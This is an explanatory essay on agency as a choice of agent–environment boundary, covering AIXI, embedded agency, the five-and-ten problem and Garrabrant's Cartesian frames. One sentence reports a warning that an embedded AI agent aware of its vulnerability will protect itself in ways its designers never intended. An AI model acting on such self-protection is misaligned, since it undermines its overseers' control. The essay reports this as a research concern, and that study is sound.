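# Agency as a chosen way of dividing the world into agent and environment

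## The line between agent and environment in standard models

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is something that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on and receives information from. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, gives as examples a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp, a computer program that buys and sells, and a corporation. The corporation is a difficult case because it contains people. An employee is both an agent and part of a larger agent, and for her the rest of the corporation belongs to the environment. Where the agent stops seems to depend on the description chosen. Computer scientists, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether "agent" names a kind of thing in the world or a way of describing things, and about whether some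 descriptions are better than others.

### The agent–environment loop

Most formal work starts from a loop in which, at each step, the agent sends the environment an action and the environment sends back an observation, often with a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring reward, uses this loop. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels, as the typical assumption when there is a single agent.

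The designer chooses where to draw the line between agent and environment. For example, an engineer who wants a robot arm to learn to stack blocks can define the action as the voltage sent to each motor. She can instead define it as a target position for the gripper, in which case the controller that turns targets into voltages is part of the environment. The arm can learn under either definition, but she has to choose one before learning begins.

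Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with no limits on its computing power, has the same structure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$ that takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and prints observations and rewards, so each program is a hypothesis about the environment. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. The innermost sum adds the weights of all programs that print a particular sequence of observations and rewards, and the bracket multiplies that sum by the total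 reward from step $k$ onwards. The remaining terms run back from the last step $m$ to the present, summing over what the environment might return and taking the best action at each step.

The AIXI formula separates agent from environment by treating actions as inputs to $U$ and observations and rewards as outputs. These percepts can inform AIXI's actions, but nothing that happens in the environment can change its policy, the rule by which it picks them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had earlier credited the label to Orseau and Ring, who were studying agents embedded in their environments in 2011 and 2012.

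*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) takes the agent–environment interface as given, defining it as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, with at least two members each. It then builds three predictive models on this interface. One predicts observations from actions, another predicts actions from observations, and the joint model predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations without treating either as an input. These models can differ greatly in size. In the paper's running example, the environment has one hidden bit, which action 0 resets at random and action 1 leaves unchanged, and the observations are noisy readings of that bit. A model that has to cover every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because repeating action 1 keeps producing new degrees of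 confidence about the bit. If the environment is coupled to a simple controller that never performs action 1 more than twice in a row, five states are enough for the joint model.

A lot therefore remains open even after the interface is in place, but no theorem in the paper derives the interface itself. Even the joint model, which Baltieri and colleagues say was inspired by the idea of embedded agency, uses histories written in the action and observation symbols of that first definition. This is not a fault in a paper about prediction, but results of this kind cannot determine where the interface belongs.

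### Agents inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find this starting point unsatisfactory for any agent that is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is part of her world. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is not given a function from her actions to what she observes, and the action she takes is itself a fact about the environment that contains her. Agents like Emmy, which they call embedded, have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

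Being smaller than the world is by itself a problem for Bayesian learning, which starts from a set of hypotheses and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about a world larger than she is. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is more powerful than any environment it considers. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is outside the class that the first one considers, so any guarantee that assumes the environment is in that class does not apply.

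An embedded agent is made of ordinary parts, so the environment can damage it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warns that an agent that takes this vulnerability into account will protect itself in ways its designers never intended.

The problem most relevant to the line between agent and environment concerns choice. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and that of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it takes the five.

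The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement. Let the statement be "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". Suppose a proof of it exists. The agent will find the proof and take the five, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true in logic. A proof would therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof, and the agent acts on it.

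Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly, since their agent's program treats the two bills differently from the outset. In a more even-handed version, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Also, not every agent without a protected boundary has been shown to fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* examines a variant called joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as more data to explain with the same rules, and notes that people usually assume it fails but have not proved it. The paper's own results on joint AIXI are partly positive and partly negative.

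The five-and-ten problem shows why the line is useful. In the loop, an action is a free input, so the model specifies what would happen if the agent took the ten. Without the line, answering that question requires a separate theory. An embedded agent still needs some way to separate its choice from the rest of the world, and Demski and Garrabrant ask for an account of how it could do so. They also note that there may be more than one way. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether one of them controls both bodies or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

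### A stick, a thermostat and a team

The question raised by robots with identical programs also comes up with ordinary objects. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, as recalled by Oskar Klein, of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the means by which the person acts and observes. Someone who taps along a dark street to find the kerb uses the stick much as she would use a hand. If she sits down and whittles it, the stick is what she is working on.

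Abel and colleagues' main example is a thermostat, where the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places without changing the wiring. If the agent is only the sensor and its switch, it observes the air temperature and acts by sending a signal to the heater. If the agent also includes the heater, its observation is the same, but its action is to release heat. If the boundary is at the walls, the agent is the whole room, including the air, and its input from outside is the weather. Holding the air at 20 degrees then means regulating its own interior, more like a body keeping its temperature than a device changing something outside itself.

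In a football team, the possible boundaries between agent and environment are nested. The same match can be described with either the whole back line or a single defender as the agent. Defenders sometimes spring an offside trap by stepping forward together, which leaves an attacker behind them in an illegal position. The back line as a whole can decide to do this, but a single defender cannot, because the others must also move and they are part of her environment. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, by Scott Garrabrant, allows for such relations, with agents inside larger agents and agents that act together as a team.

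### Possible worlds, carvings and factorizations

Three terms help state more exactly what these cases have in common. A *possible world* is one complete way things could go, at a chosen level of detail, which might be the path of every particle or only the final score of a game. A *carving* is any way of describing one world as an agent combined with an environment. A *factorization* describes a set of possible worlds as all the combinations of independent choices, such as every state of the agent paired with every state of the environment.

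Even a tiny set of worlds can have several factorizations. In a room where the heater is on or off and the window is open or shut, there are four possible worlds, and the obvious factors are the heater and the window. A third possible factor is whether the two match, with the heater on and the window open, or the heater off and the window shut. Each of these three factors splits the worlds evenly, and any two of them together determine which world is actual. The four worlds therefore factor in three ways, and since either factor in a pair can be treated as the agent, there are six carvings into agent and environment.

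Perhaps nobody chooses whether a heater and a window match, but that claim relies on something beyond the set of worlds itself, such as knowledge of what causes what. Much of the dispute is about whether such considerations can single out one way of dividing the world into agent and environment.

A carving may allow several combinations of choices to lead to the same world, as when a power cut leaves the room cold whatever the thermostat's setting. Such a carving is not a factorization, because in a factorization each combination gives a different world.

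### Frame-relative, observer-relative, arbitrary

The existence of many ways to divide the world into agent and environment does not by itself establish two further claims. The first is that being an agent is *frame-relative*, meaning that "this system is an agent" is true or false only once somebody has specified a division. The second is that the choice of division is *arbitrary*, meaning that no reason favours one option over another.

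The heater and the window show that there are many ways to draw the line between agent and environment. That does not make agency frame-relative, because a property can stay the same under every description. Madagascar, for example, is an island in every map projection. A test for agency might likewise give the same result for a system wherever one draws the line, but each test has to be checked separately.

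A quantity can be relative to a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train has no speed relative to the carriage and a high speed relative to the track. Speed is always relative to a frame, but an engineer calculating braking distances has good reason to measure it against the track.

Abel and colleagues say that a system's agency depends on "arbitrary commitments" about the boundary, the source of action, the goals and what counts as adaptation. Together, these commitments make up what they call a *reference frame*. But they also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and propose comparing such principles as future work. That comparison would have little point if no reason could ever favour one frame over another, so by "arbitrary" they may mean only that the system under study does not settle the choice.

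A fact is *observer-relative*, by contrast, if it depends on the knowledge, abilities or interests of whoever describes the system. Whether one defender can spring the offside trap alone is frame-relative, but once the division between agent and environment is fixed, a coach and a spectator who reason correctly will agree on the answer. Which division each of them chooses may well depend on what they know and care about.

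Bohr, the source of the stick example, seems to have accepted a movable line in some settings without thinking that its position was always a matter of choice. Halvorson (2025), in *Niels Bohr*, quotes him on how psychological experiences differ by "different placings of the separation" between what a person attends to and what the person counts as "ourselves". In physics, on Halvorson's reading, Bohr aimed to eliminate reference to the perceiving subject, and he thought physicists could do so by stating openly the conditions under which they give a description. *Bohr, QBism, and Beyond* (2019) goes further, claiming that Bohr put the line between the observer and the apparatus and did not regard that as a matter of choice. On this account, he refused to follow Wolfgang Pauli in treating measuring instruments as extensions of the observer's senses, which is close to the stick case.

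The main positions on agency divide along these distinctions. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the split between agent and environment as a choice and represent it as a set of options for the agent, a set for the environment, and a function from each pair to a world. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde belong to a tradition which holds that certain systems, above all living cells, produce their own boundary. Abel and colleagues start from their 2009 definition of agency but argue that every mark of agency in it depends on a reference frame. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent when treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires, is a useful way to predict its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues (2023) look for agents with causal tests, which they apply within a model whose variables somebody has already chosen.

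## Cartesian frames: the split as a choice

Scott Garrabrant's framework begins with a set of possible worlds that has no agent in it, and brings an agent in by choosing a way to split those worlds up. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set of worlds $W$ as two sets and a function:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's options, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from combining option $a$ with option $e$. The definition doesn't include time, input or output channels, or reward. It also has no rule for picking an option, because it concerns only what the agent could do. Mathematicians had already studied objects of this form as Chu spaces, so the new part is mainly the interpretation of one set as an agent and the other as its environment.

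A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in every cell. In Garrabrant's running example, a person either carries an umbrella ($u$) or does not ($n$), and the weather is either rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). That makes four worlds, and $ur$ is the one with an umbrella and rain:

$$C_1=\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s\\ \hline u & ur & us\\ n & nr & ns\end{array}$$

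Decision theorists use the same kind of table to find the best row. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) instead studies how one table of acts relates to another over the same worlds, and what happens to the acts when the worlds are described in more or less detail.

### What an agent can control and observe

In this framework a fact is a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. "She has an umbrella" is the set $\{ur,us\}$. A fact $S$ is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside $S$, *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside it, and *controllable* if it is both:

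$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Ensure}(C)&=\{S\subseteq W \mid \exists a\in A\ \ \forall e\in E,\ \ a\cdot e\in S\}\\ \mathrm{Prevent}(C)&=\{S\subseteq W \mid \exists a\in A\ \ \forall e\in E,\ \ a\cdot e\notin S\}\\ \mathrm{Ctrl}(C)&=\mathrm{Ensure}(C)\cap\mathrm{Prevent}(C)\end{aligned}$$

Ensurable facts are close to what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey meant by an act, which Garrabrant and colleagues quote as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Controllable facts replace the outputs of the agent–environment loop and include distant consequences as well as immediate ones. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the theory therefore depends less on questions such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says.

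Observation takes the place of inputs, and its definition is less obvious. A fact $S$ is *observable* if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has an option that amounts to "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise do $a_1$". Such an option $a$ has to satisfy, for every $e$ in $E$,

$$a\cdot e\in S\Rightarrow a\cdot e=a_0\cdot e,\qquad a\cdot e\notin S\Rightarrow a\cdot e=a_1\cdot e.$$

On this definition, an agent can observe something if it can make its choice depend on it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the framework in his *Alignment Newsletter*, points out that this criterion is all-or-nothing, so a fact is not observable if the agent lacks even one of the conditional policies.

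In $C_1$ the person decides without knowing the weather. Suppose instead that she sees the weather before she decides. She then has two further options, to carry the umbrella exactly when it rains ($u\leftrightarrow r$) or exactly when it is sunny ($u\leftrightarrow s$). In a third version a meteor may strike before she is born, which adds a column $m$ and a world that is also called $m$:

$$C_2=\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s\\ \hline u & ur & us\\ n & nr & ns\\ u\leftrightarrow r & ur & ns\\ u\leftrightarrow s & nr & us\end{array}\qquad\qquad C_3=\begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m\\ \hline u & ur & us & m\\ n & nr & ns & m\\ u\leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m\\ u\leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m\end{array}$$

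Garrabrant's definitions give the following results. "Match" means that she has an umbrella if and only if it rains, and a fact is trivial if it is true in every world or in none.

| Frame | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$, blind | umbrella, no umbrella | only the trivial facts |
| $C_2$, sees the weather | umbrella, no umbrella, match, no match | rain, sun, and the trivial facts |
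| $C_3$, meteor possible | nothing | rain, sun, meteor, and every combination of them |

The blind agent cannot observe rain because "if it rains carry the umbrella, otherwise leave it" would need the row $ur, ns$, which $C_1$ lacks. She can ensure some weaker facts that she does not control. For instance, she can ensure that "I have an umbrella or it is raining" is true by carrying the umbrella, but she cannot ensure that it is false, because that would take sunshine.

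The meteor removes all control, because every row of $C_3$ contains $m$. Any fact she can ensure must be true in the meteor world, and any fact she can prevent must be false there, so she cannot have both options for the same fact. She can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor, she carries an umbrella. Garrabrant also defines an operation called *assuming*, which deletes columns. Assuming that there is no meteor turns $C_3$ back into $C_2$ and restores the four controllable facts.

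Oddly, the meteor counts as observable for someone who would not exist if it struck. All four of her options have the same result in that column, so she satisfies the "if meteor" half of any conditional policy by default. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges the oddity and keeps the definition.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

The blind agent controls her umbrella and observes nothing, and the sighted agent observes the weather without controlling it. This is an instance of a general theorem that no fact is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

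To see why, suppose the person could condition her choice on whether she has an umbrella. She would then need the option "if I have an umbrella, leave it at home; if I have none, take it", which nobody can carry out.

The general proof starts with the lemma that if a fact $S$ is observable, each column lies entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it. Suppose some column $e$ did not. Then there would be options $a_0$ and $a_1$ with $a_0\cdot e$ outside $S$ and $a_1\cdot e$ inside $S$. Since $S$ is observable, the agent has an option $a$ for "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise do $a_1$". If $a\cdot e$ is inside $S$, it must equal $a_0\cdot e$, which is outside. If $a\cdot e$ is outside $S$, it must equal $a_1\cdot e$, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions, so the lemma holds.

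Now suppose that $S$ is also controllable. Then one row lies entirely inside $S$ and another entirely outside it. Any column crosses both rows, so the truth value of $S$ changes within that column, which contradicts the lemma. This argument assumes there is at least one column. With no columns, every row lies both inside and outside every set, so every fact is trivially both controllable and observable.

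The converse of the lemma is false. In $C_1$ the weather is constant down each column, yet the blind agent cannot observe it. For an agent to observe a fact, the environment must completely determine that fact, and the agent must have enough options to respond to it.

The theorem has some strange consequences at the extremes. A bystander with a single option, facing four columns that contain the four worlds, can observe everything, because someone with only one option automatically follows every conditional policy. An agent with four options and a single column, who simply picks which world is actual, can observe nothing, because the agent's choice settles everything and leaves nothing to condition on. This account of observing fits receiving an input better than going to look at something.

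### Three umbrella frames and many more

So far the person has always been the agent and the weather has always belonged to the environment. Nothing in the four worlds requires that. Here is $C_1$ beside two other frames on the same worlds:

$$C_1=\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s\\ \hline u & ur & us\\ n & nr & ns\end{array}\qquad C_1^*=\begin{array}{c|cc} & u & n\\ \hline r & ur & nr\\ s & us & ns\end{array}\qquad C_M=\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s\\ \hline \text{match} & ur & ns\\ \text{no match} & nr & us\end{array}$$

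$C_1^*$ is the transpose of $C_1$, with agent and environment swapped. Its agent sets the weather, and the umbrella is part of its environment. Garrabrant calls this the *dual*, and every frame has one because the definition is symmetric in $A$ and $E$. In $C_M$ the agent sets whether the umbrella matches the weather. It can guarantee a match but not an umbrella, since each row contains one world with an umbrella and one without.

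"The agent controls whether there is an umbrella" is therefore true in $C_1$ and false in both $C_1^*$ and $C_M$. Control is frame-relative.

The two rows of $C_M$ are also rows of $C_2$, the frame of the person who sees the weather, though $C_M$ may look contrived because people decide about umbrellas and only indirectly about matches. If she resolves to ignore the weather, she keeps the rows $u$ and $n$, and her frame becomes $C_1$. If she resolves to follow either "umbrella when it rains" or "umbrella when it is sunny", her frame becomes $C_M$. One could call carrying and not carrying her basic options and treat the other two as policies built from them, or take those two as basic and build carrying and not carrying from them. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly favours neither reading.

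It is possible to count how many frames of this kind there are. The count is elementary arithmetic and does not come from Garrabrant's work. Take a frame with $m$ agent options and $n$ environment options in which every pair of options leads to a different world, so that there are $mn$ worlds. There are $(mn)!$ ways to place the worlds in the grid. Reordering the rows or the columns only relabels the options, so one divides by $m!$ and by $n!$:

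$$\frac{(mn)!}{m!\,n!}$$

For two options on each side, this gives $24/4=6$, the same as the number of carvings of the heater and the window. For three on each side it gives 10,080, and for four it gives $16!/(24\times 24)=36{,}324{,}288{,}000$. These counts exclude frames such as $C_2$, in which the same world appears in several cells.

One of the six 2-by-2 frames deserves a closer look. Let the agent set the umbrella, as in $C_1$, but let the environment set whether umbrella and weather match:

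$$C_1'=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{match} & \text{no match}\\ \hline u & ur & us\\ n & ns & nr\end{array}$$

The rows of $C_1'$ contain the same worlds as the rows of $C_1$, so the agent controls the same facts, and in both frames observes only the trivial ones. But the frames differ on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the agent carries her umbrella and it rains. If she had left it at home, it would still have rained in $C_1$, but the sun would have shone in $C_1'$. Most people would call $C_1'$ absurd, but only because they know that umbrellas do not affect the weather. Comparing what the two agents can control and observe would not reveal this difference, which matters for any selection test based on those notions.

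### Moving a choice across the line

A less drastic way to change frames than swapping agent and environment is to move part of a choice from one to the other. Shah gives the example of Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If she knows three recipes and two restaurants, she has five options. *Externalizing* the choice between cooking and eating out makes it part of the environment. The remaining agent must be ready for both cases, so each of its options consists of one recipe and one restaurant. It therefore has six options instead of five, even though it controls less than Alice did.

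In symbols, let $B$ be a partition of $A$ into blocks, here the block of recipes and the block of restaurants. An option of the new agent is a function $q$ that picks one member from each block. An option of the new environment is a pair of a block $b$ and an old environment option $e$, and the resulting world is

$$q\star(b,e)=q(b)\cdot e.$$

*Internalizing* goes in the other direction. One divides the environment's options into blocks, and the agent gets to choose the block.

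Internalizing and externalizing do not always undo each other, as the umbrella example shows. Internalizing the weather in $C_1$ gives the blind agent control of both the umbrella and the weather, so it has four options and the environment has one. Externalizing the weather again leaves an agent that needs one umbrella decision for rain and another for sun, which makes four options against two kinds of weather. The result is not $C_1$ but $C_2$, where the agent can see the weather.

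If we start from $C_2$ instead, the same round trip leads back to $C_2$ once we merge duplicate rows. Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent when they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, because two acts with the same result in every environment are the same act for the agent. The round trip gives another way to define observation. A fact is observable when moving it into the agent and back out leaves the frame as it was. Garrabrant proved this definition equivalent to the original for agents with at least one option.

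Externalizing also lets Garrabrant describe time, which the definition of a frame leaves out. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of his 2020 series, two players produce a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe has four options: pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or reverse it. Yosef has eight, since he picks a first digit and then one of four ways for the third digit to depend on the second. The second digit is not observable in his frame because, when Zoe copies, it is 0 in some rows and 1 in others, which the lemma rules out for anything observable.

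Yet Yosef can take Zoe's digit into account when he picks the third. To capture this, Garrabrant externalizes the first digit. The new environment fixes the first two digits, and the new agent has sixteen options, one for each way the third digit could depend on those two. Yosef can now observe the second digit but no longer controls the first. Garrabrant proves in general that externalizing more of an agent's past choices never enlarges the set of facts it controls and never shrinks the set of facts it observes.

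So in this framework, Yosef before his first move and Yosef after it are different agents with different environments. The earlier Yosef's decision is part of the later Yosef's environment.

### Agents inside agents

In Garrabrant's terms, a defender in the offside trap is a *subagent* of the back line she belongs to. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, another post in the series, distinguishes agents with fewer options from agents with less refined options.

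An agent that has made a commitment has fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. Here the "worlds" are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{rain} & \text{cloud} & \text{sun}\\ \hline \text{seaside} & 1 & 5 & 7\\ \text{highway} & 5 & 5 & 5\\ \text{country} & 6 & 6 & 6\end{array}$$

If she commits to avoiding the country road, the bottom row disappears and the environment stays the same. The driver with two rows is an *additive* subagent of the driver with three, because adding the missing option back gives the larger agent.

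A member of a team is a *multiplicative* subagent of the team. Suppose one member chooses $x$, her teammates choose $y$, and the rest of the world contributes $z$, and let $f(x,y,z)$ be the resulting world. The team's frame has the pairs $(x,y)$ as the agent's options and $z$ as the environment. The member's frame has $x$ as the agent's options and the pairs $(y,z)$ as the environment. Both frames use the same function $f$ and differ only in whether $y$ belongs to the agent or the environment.

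Shah illustrates this with a red button that Alice or Bob can press. As a team, they control whether somebody presses it. If Alice alone is the agent, she can ensure a press by pressing the button herself, but she cannot prevent one, because Bob is part of her environment. The offside trap works the other way, since a single defender can prevent it by staying back but cannot ensure it. In both cases the team controls something that none of its members controls.

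The members' frames don't always determine the team's frame. If the worlds specify only whether the button was pressed, Alice's and Bob's frames are both consistent with there being a third person, Charlie, who might press it too. If the worlds also specify who pressed it, the two frames do determine the team's frame.

The general definition of a subagent covers both kinds. $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if there is a smaller game whose possible outcomes are $D$'s options, and playing that game inside $D$'s environment gives a frame equivalent to $C$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any such relation breaks down into two steps. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and what remains is then divided among team members. A department in a company, or an employee in a department, would fit this pattern. They hope philosophers will use the definition to ask when a group of rational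 people makes up a rational group, since the same standard could then apply to the group's options and to each member's.

### Coarser descriptions

A carving also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Given a function $p$ from detailed worlds to coarser ones, we can replace each cell $a\cdot e$ of a frame with $p(a\cdot e)$ and keep the agent's and environment's options the same. If a fact makes sense at both levels of detail, the replacement never changes whether the agent can control it, but it can change whether the agent observes it.

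The example in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, also from Garrabrant's series, is an AI system that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The system can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or deliberately wrongly. It can also give a fixed answer without computing anything and stay cool, or give a fixed answer while wasting energy and become hot. Each cell shows whether the answer is right and what happens to the temperature:

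| Option | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute, answer wrongly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without computing | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without computing | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Say "prime" and waste energy | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "not prime" and waste energy | wrong, hot | right, hot |

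In this frame, the system does not observe whether the number is prime. The policy "if it is prime, do as the cool 'prime' option does; otherwise do as the cool 'not prime' option does" would always answer correctly and keep the machine cool, but no row does this. If the description leaves out temperature, the last two rows become duplicates of the two cool ones. The four remaining rows cover every way of responding to the number, so the system does observe whether it is prime.

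Both descriptions are correct. The system behaves differently when it reacts to the number than when it gives a fixed answer, and the heat is a trace of that difference. The reaction counts as a pure "if this, then that" only in a description that leaves out the heat. Both descriptions draw the same line between agent and environment, so what an agent observes depends on the chosen level of detail as well as on where the line is drawn.

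A related problem in decision theory is Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which asks how one can be sure that the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a fuller one. Garrabrant and colleagues offer moving between coarse and detailed frames as a tool for studying that problem, but they do not claim to have solved it.

### Partitioning objects and factoring states

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant (2022) explains why he rejects the view that the world comes in objects and that one can identify an agent just by listing the objects that belong to it. Someone who holds this view could accept everything above and still think that most of the 36 billion frames are a mathematical curiosity.

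Suppose a world consists of objects, each of which can be in various states. A state of the world assigns a state to every object. One way to single out an agent is to partition the objects into those inside it and those outside it. Another is to factor the set of world states as $S=A\times E$, where $A$ contains the agent's possible states and $E$ the environment's. Every partition of the objects yields a factorization of the states, since the states of the inside and the outside together determine the state of the world, but many factorizations do not come from any partition.

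Only two of the six ways to divide the heater and the window into agent and environment separate the two objects. The other four use the factor "whether they match", which is not an object. Divisions that separate objects become a much smaller share of the total as objects are added. Four on–off switches have sixteen joint states. There are six ways to pick two of the switches as the agent, but about 36 billion one-to-one frames with four options on each side.

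Garrabrant's practical reason for wanting the larger class is that some agents are not collections of objects. A list of atoms may be enough to describe a bacterium, but a gene exists in copies across many bodies, and a meme (an idea or habit that spreads by imitation) passes between brains, books and hard drives. An algorithm may run on two computers at once. A list of both machines' atoms would include their fans and casings but leave out what matters most, that both copies return the same answer. "What this algorithm returns" is a feature of the state of the world, as is "whether heater and window match". *Boundaries vs Frames* adds the case of an ordinary organism whose environment is predicting it. The predictor's notes depend on what the organism will do, so the environment is not independent of the organism, even though it contains none of the organism's atoms.

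Garrabrant also predicts that such informational organisms will become increasingly powerful relative to physical ones. His case for factoring states does not depend on this prediction, since genes and algorithms already exist.

He also has a more theoretical reason. A list of objects already factors the world's states, and the list could be wrong. Starting from it treats half the problem as already solved, though he admits this argument is weaker than it sounds. In his later work on finite factored sets, he hoped to find a single true factorization underneath all the others. By 2022 he doubted that there was one and thought it might be necessary to reason with several frames that no finer factorization combines. In the heater and window example, no finer factorization contains both "heater and window" and "heater and match", because four worlds are too few to split further.

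Andrew Critch, whose writing on boundaries had prompted the post, agreed with the distinction but objected to the terminology. He wanted to keep using "boundary" for social boundaries too, which rarely follow the division of the world into particles, and he proposed calling the two operations partition and factorization. Garrabrant accepted the point.

Both operations as described so far leave nothing between agent and environment. Real boundaries have thickness. A cell membrane, for example, touches both the inside and the outside, and each constrains the state of the other through it. Garrabrant allows for this by treating the boundary as belonging to both sides. The agent and the environment can then vary independently only once the state of the boundary is fixed.

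### Free choice in a deterministic world

Every frame is defined on the assumption that the agent can choose freely among its options, so Shah concludes that the formalism cannot apply directly to deterministic physical laws. If the state of the universe this morning and the laws of physics together lead to $ur$, then the other three cells of the umbrella matrix contain worlds that were never going to happen, and it is unclear in what sense the person had a second option.

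Shah answers that a frame models what agency looks like from the inside. A person at her front door does not know which cell is actual, and she has to compare the rows to decide. The frame does not specify which row she will choose, so it cannot conflict with laws that determine her choice. Each of the four worlds may be a fully deterministic history with its own starting conditions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* similarly describes a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of possible worlds.

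This reply shows that frames are consistent with determinism, but it leaves open where the matrix comes from. Physics may supply the four histories, but it does not directly determine which of them belong in the same column. That grouping determines what would have happened if the person had left her umbrella at home. $C_1$ and $C_1'$ contain the same histories but give opposite answers. *Boundaries vs Frames* acknowledges that all the counterfactuals come from the factorization into agent and environment.

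A Cartesian frame with one row for each bill would solve the five-and-ten problem at once, but only because somebody who already knew the right answers had filled in the cells. The formalism lets us state an answer precisely, but it doesn't give us a method for finding one.

The set of worlds also makes it hard to represent uncertainty about logical or mathematical facts. Someone who hasn't worked out whether a large number is prime has to take both possibilities seriously, but one of them is true in no possible world. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant calls extending his framework to this kind of uncertainty a major open problem.

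The definition requires so little that almost anything can fill the role of agent. Shah deliberately picks the atmosphere as the agent and the ice sheets as its environment. The world is hot if the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice sheets melt, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. By "choosing" to trap sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral. It controls nothing at this level of detail, since the neutral world appears in both of its rows. But if the description also includes whether the atmosphere traps sunlight, then the atmosphere controls that, just as the person with the umbrella controls whether she carries it. Shah says that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, and most people would agree, but they would need a reason from outside the theory of frames.

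## The view that some systems draw their own boundary

A long tradition in biology and philosophy holds that agents differ from other things in what they do, partly in that they keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. This view gives a reason not to call the atmosphere an agent, since an observer has to pick it out as a separate part of the world from the ice sheets. A bacterium, on this view, is a separate thing whether or not anyone describes it.

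Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* that an agent has to define its own boundary. They accept that an observer can separate a system from its environment in many arbitrary ways. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because the grouping is useful to somebody. Physical forces hold a planetary system together, but people still decide by convention what belongs to it. The authors reason that if every boundary came from an observer, the observer's own boundary would need another observer.

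### Three conditions for agency

Most earlier definitions of an agent use words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. Barandiaran and colleagues find a common core in these definitions: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. They make each part of this a condition for agency.

*Individuality* requires the system to define its own identity and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by producing its membrane and the machinery inside, but gas in a container does not, because the container holds the gas together.

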